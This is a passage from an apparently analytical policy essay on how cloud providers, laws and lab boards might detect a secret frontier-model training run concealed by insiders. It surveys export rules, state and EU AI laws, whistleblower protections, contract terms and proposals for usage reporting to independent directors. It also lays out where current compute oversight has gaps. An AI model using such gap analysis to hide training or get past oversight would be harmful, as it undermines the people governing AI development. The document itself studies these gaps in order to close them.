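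An executive at the provider who wanted to hide a training run could assign a few trusted engineers to the machines, record the job under a code name and tell everyone else that the customer wanted privacy. An engineer who noticed something odd might report it to the person hiding it. The provider's records are useful mainly because people inside the lab can't easily alter them, and that advantage disappears if someone senior at the provider can alter them.

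Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't be able to avoid oversight by calling its use of its own data centres internal. Such a rule would make the company keep records, but someone outside the company would still have to check them.

### Identity checks on foreign customers

US rules on who may rent accelerators mainly concern foreign customers, especially Chinese ones. For years the rules covered shipping a chip to China but not renting a Chinese company remote access to one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, took the view in 2009 that the controls did not apply to cloud computing. It repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

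BIS narrowed that exemption with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting machines in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to foreign companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

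The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, a score that depends on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Capacity in linked data centres counts together, and a later change of customer can trigger the licence requirement. Operators that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

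A provider therefore has to find out who ultimately owns its customers and add up what they rent. BIS had introduced similar checks for some chip exports in January 2026 by requiring licence applicants to list remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

None of this requires a provider to find out what a customer is training, and an American lab raises no concern under the rule. The checks might catch insiders who rented machines through a Chinese shell company, but they wouldn't catch those who used one in Delaware.

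### Reporting duties that never took effect

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes a draft rule that the Department of Commerce published in January 2024 under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. The rule would have required cloud providers to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, and to include the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. The draft did not explain how a provider should judge what a model could do. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

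The order also required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power, and labs to report their own largest training runs. It did not require providers to report an American customer's runs. If a few people at an American lab had hidden a run from the rest of the lab, the government would have received no report of it.

California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic labs. The bill applied to operators of clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 accelerators at the speed used in earlier examples. When a customer rented enough capacity to train one of the very large models covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

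- record who the customer was and how it paid
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's jobs promptly

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Even if he had signed it, the operator would have had to report a training run only if the attorney general asked. The operator's questions about what the lab planned to train would also have been answered by the lab's usual contacts, who might not have known about a secret project. The small supplier in the earlier example, with 40,000 accelerators, would have been below the threshold.

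### Duties under current AI safety laws

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the bill's four main duties. Certain developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before they release a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. A company that only rents out machines has none of these duties. Google has them for its own frontier models, but not for models Anthropic trains on Google's machines.

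SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and later changes. A secretly retrained copy of a frontier model would therefore probably still be covered, even if the retraining took very little computing power. A lab that left such a copy out of its risk assessments might break the law without its leadership knowing, but a provider that noticed the copy would break no law by staying silent.

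A provider could contact the state, because SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents too. But an unexplained training run wouldn't qualify by itself, because the law defines these incidents mostly by harm that has already happened, such as a death after somebody steals a model's weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect around the same time. Both place duties on large developers, and neither appears to require a cloud provider to report a customer's run. Illinois will also require developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to another Morrison Foerster article, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

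The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a model, not the one that rents out the machines. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations, or when it learns that the model will. The secret run in the earlier example used about four times as many. But the Act mainly covers models that somebody puts on the EU market, so a model a few insiders kept for themselves might fall outside it. The company that rents out the machines has no equivalent duty to notify anyone.

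### Protection for the provider's employees

If the provider decided to say nothing, one of its engineers might still want to report what they saw. But SB 53's whistleblower rules protect the developer's own staff. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, a large developer must let certain employees report anonymously if they believe that its activities pose a catastrophic danger or break the law. According to Greenberg Traurig (2025), the developer must send the employee monthly updates and give its officers and directors summaries of the reports every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the developer doesn't have to share it with that person.

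This would be a good way to tell a board about a secret project, but it is open only to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes many of the lab's own researchers, as well as engineers at Amazon. Other laws cover more people.

| Law | Whom it protects | Would it protect a provider's engineer who reported a lab? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A developer's employees who work on critical safety risks | No |
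| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees who report a suspected breach of the law | Probably, if the lab may have broken a law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees who report their employer's conduct | Probably not |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Mainly employees who report their employer's conduct | Probably not |
| EU whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including at another organisation they deal with | Probably, if the lab may have broken the AI Act or another law the directive covers |

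The laws that might help apply only when someone suspects a breach of the law, and it isn't clear that secretly training a model is illegal in itself. The insiders might be misusing company property or deceiving shareholders, but an engineer who had seen only 20,000 busy accelerators would have little evidence of either.

The engineer might also worry about revealing trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. It does not protect someone who takes the same information to a journalist.

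### Whom the provider may tell

A confidentiality clause normally prevents a provider from giving a customer's information to outsiders, but not from giving it to the customer. The customer is the lab as a company, not the people who ordered the machines, so a provider could probably write to the lab's directors about a strange job without breaching the contract.

A provider would have difficulty reaching the lab's independent directors. Contracts usually name an address for formal notices, and a letter sent there might go to the lab's legal department. If the chief executive was behind the project, the head of that department might well show the chief executive the letter first. A provider with shares in the lab has other contacts, and a careful provider would write to several independent directors at once.

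Telling the government is harder. The standard AWS terms protect usage data less than customer content, but the US Stored Communications Act may add some protection. It limits when companies that sell computing or storage to the public can voluntarily give customers' records to a government agency. The exceptions include the customer's consent and an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury. It is unclear whether a lab with a specially negotiated contract counts as part of "the public", so a provider's lawyers would probably want a court order before handing anything over.

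### Power to cut off a lab

Providers can usually suspend customers. The standard AWS agreement allows it if a customer's use threatens Amazon's systems, might make Amazon liable to someone else, or breaks the agreement. Microsoft used a similar power when it switched off some of the Israeli defence ministry's services.

A secret training run might not give the provider any of these grounds. The lab has paid for the machines, and its staff are using them for the kind of work it rented them for. The AWS agreement makes customers responsible for what happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, so Amazon has little reason to ask whether the board approved a job.

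SpaceX may have a broader right over Anthropic, but nobody has confirmed it. In May 2026, after SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Elon Musk posted that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's models did things that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release didn't mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Cape Fear Advisors later compared the terms the two companies had disclosed to investors, and listed an ordinary right to cancel but no clause about harm to humanity. SpaceX argued that it didn't have to publish the agreements themselves, so an undisclosed clause could exist.

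Even if it does, the condition Musk described depends on what Anthropic's AI does. A secret model still in training might not have done anything yet. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harming humanity, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

SpaceX doesn't need a reason to use its ordinary right to cancel, but cancelling would take longer than the 60 days the insiders needed in the earlier example. In May, Gizmodo reported that Musk had described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. The companies have since agreed to longer terms, under which SpaceX couldn't take back the first machines before early April 2027.

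If SpaceX cancelled the lease, it would also be hard to tell why. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* noted that the short lease would let SpaceX take the machines back if it needed them to train its own model, Grok. SpaceX told the SEC something similar about how it could use the capacity.

A provider that had identified the right machines could stop just those, but a mistake would be expensive. If it wrongly shut down an approved job on 20,000 accelerators, the lab would lose $960,000 worth of computing a day at $2 per accelerator-hour, as well as time on a project that might be urgent.

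### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues want governments to give providers clearer responsibilities. They describe four roles, some of which would be more useful than others against a secret project.

| Role | What the provider would do | Effect on a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect weights, code and data from theft | Little, because the insiders already have access |
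| Record keeper | Keep usage data and link them to real customers | Investigators could check a tip, even a year later |
| Verifier | Check a customer's identity and what it has reported about its large jobs | The provider might find a run that the lab's report left out |
| Enforcer | Report violations or restrict access, following rules set in advance | The provider could stop a run, if it broke one of the rules |

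Heim and colleagues think a provider should often keep its records private until it receives a valid legal demand, but that regulators might require automatic reports of very large training runs. They also wanted the US government to extend the checks in Executive Order 14110 to American customers whose computing use reached frontier levels. Trump revoked the order, which removed the basis for that plan, though Congress or a state could still pass something similar.

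Airlines and cloud providers, like banks, already do this kind of work. Airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse them boarding, and cloud providers must report child sexual abuse material. The law defines what each of these companies has to look for. A rule about secret projects would be much harder to write, because the same training run can be secret or approved depending on what the lab's directors know. A computation threshold avoids this problem, but it would miss any secret run below it.

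### Constitutional limits

Lu argues that US law would prevent the government from making providers look too closely. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't normally restrict private companies. But if a law forced a provider to examine its customers' data when it had no reason of its own to look, a court might treat the provider as the government's agent. Customers who had encrypted their data would have a stronger claim to privacy.

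Usage totals have weaker protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they willingly give to a company. A customer can hardly object to the provider knowing how many machines it rented, since the provider needs that number for billing.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Lu thinks the government could probably require providers to report objective facts, such as how long a training run lasted. Orders to judge whether a model was dangerous, or to build a tool for decrypting customers' data, would be harder to defend. Lu treats code as expression, so an order to write that tool would be compelled speech.

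Lu's article is a student note in a law journal, and no court appears to have ruled on a law of this kind. If Lu is right, the government could probably make providers report a job's existence and scale, but would have much more trouble making them report its purpose. It is less clear whether the government could make them report the kind of job. If a provider infers from power readings that a job is probably training, a court might consider this a fact or an opinion. If a law required providers to report "suspicious" training runs, they would plainly have to give opinions.

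Heim and colleagues' proposal mostly avoids these problems because it relies on non-confidential information that providers largely already have. Lu's objections matter much more for proposals that would have providers read a lab's code or data.

### Trade secrets and the power of cloud companies

Labs would also object to sending the government a list of their large training runs. A competitor who saw the list might learn that a lab had moved half its machines to a new kind of model months before the lab announced anything, and every agency that held a copy could leak it. Labs already guard less sensitive figures. Rijo reported that Anthropic blacked out chip prices and revenue targets when it published its contracts with suppliers. SEC rules allow a company to redact details that it treats as confidential and that aren't material to investors.

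Enforcement duties would also give some cloud providers more power over their competitors. Google could delay Anthropic's next model by flagging a training run and stopping it during an investigation. Google could benefit from the delay even if it acted in good faith. A lab with several suppliers could move the work, but few suppliers would have 100,000 free accelerators.

Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be small, because the rules would apply only to providers with very large AI clusters and to customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This is a good answer to the worry that new rules would burden small companies, but a weaker one for a lab like Anthropic, whose largest suppliers are also its rivals. A government could reduce the risk to such a lab by letting providers report problems but having a court or regulator decide whether to stop a run.

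### Sending the records to the lab's board

A lab's board could get many of the benefits without a new law. It could instruct each provider to send a monthly statement directly to a committee of independent directors, or to an outside auditor those directors choose. The statement would give the total accelerator-hours the provider supplied and list every job above a certain size, with its dates, number of accelerators and estimated computation. It would contain no code, data or weights.

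Auditors already do something similar with banks. They ask a bank to confirm a company's balance and send the answer straight to them, so that nobody at the company can change it. When the Italian food company Parmalat collapsed in 2003, Bank of America announced that a letter confirming almost €4 billion in one of the company's accounts was a forgery.

In the earlier example, the auditor would see a 60-day job on 20,000 accelerators and compare it with a list of projects the board had approved. If nothing on the list matched, the auditor could ask to see the job's checkpoints and training data. Because the provider would only be sending a customer the customer's own records, it wouldn't have to suspect anybody or decide whether to risk its relationship with the lab.

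This would also avoid most of the legal problems. The lab would have consented, so the provider would not breach its confidentiality clause. Lu's constitutional objections wouldn't apply because no government would have ordered a search. Competitors would learn nothing new as long as each provider reported only on its own machines.

The board would have to make the arrangement hard to cancel. A chief executive could otherwise tell the provider to send the statements elsewhere, so the contract should require the provider to warn the directors about any such request. The auditor would also need a statement from every supplier, and Anthropic has at least eight. The auditor could then compare the statements with the lab's payments and might find a supplier the board didn't know about, unless the insiders had paid it themselves.

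Many providers would have to do new work to produce the list of jobs, especially for labs that rent bare metal, where the provider has to infer jobs from network traffic. A provider could send only the totals much sooner, but the totals would be far less useful because a secret run is easy to mistake for idle machines or unrecorded experiments.

The minimum size for jobs on the list would be hard to choose. The earlier minimum of 5,000 accelerators for a week kept the list short enough for one person to check. A minimum of 1,000 accelerators for a day could put as many as 30,000 jobs on the list in 60 days, too many for even a careful person to check. Even that list would miss a retraining job that used a few hundred accelerators.

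The directors might also be loyal to the person behind the project, particularly if that person controls enough votes to replace them. The statement would then have to go to someone the company couldn't dismiss, such as a regulator or an auditor appointed by one. The lab would no longer be asking for its own records voluntarily, and the government would have to deal with Lu's objections after all.
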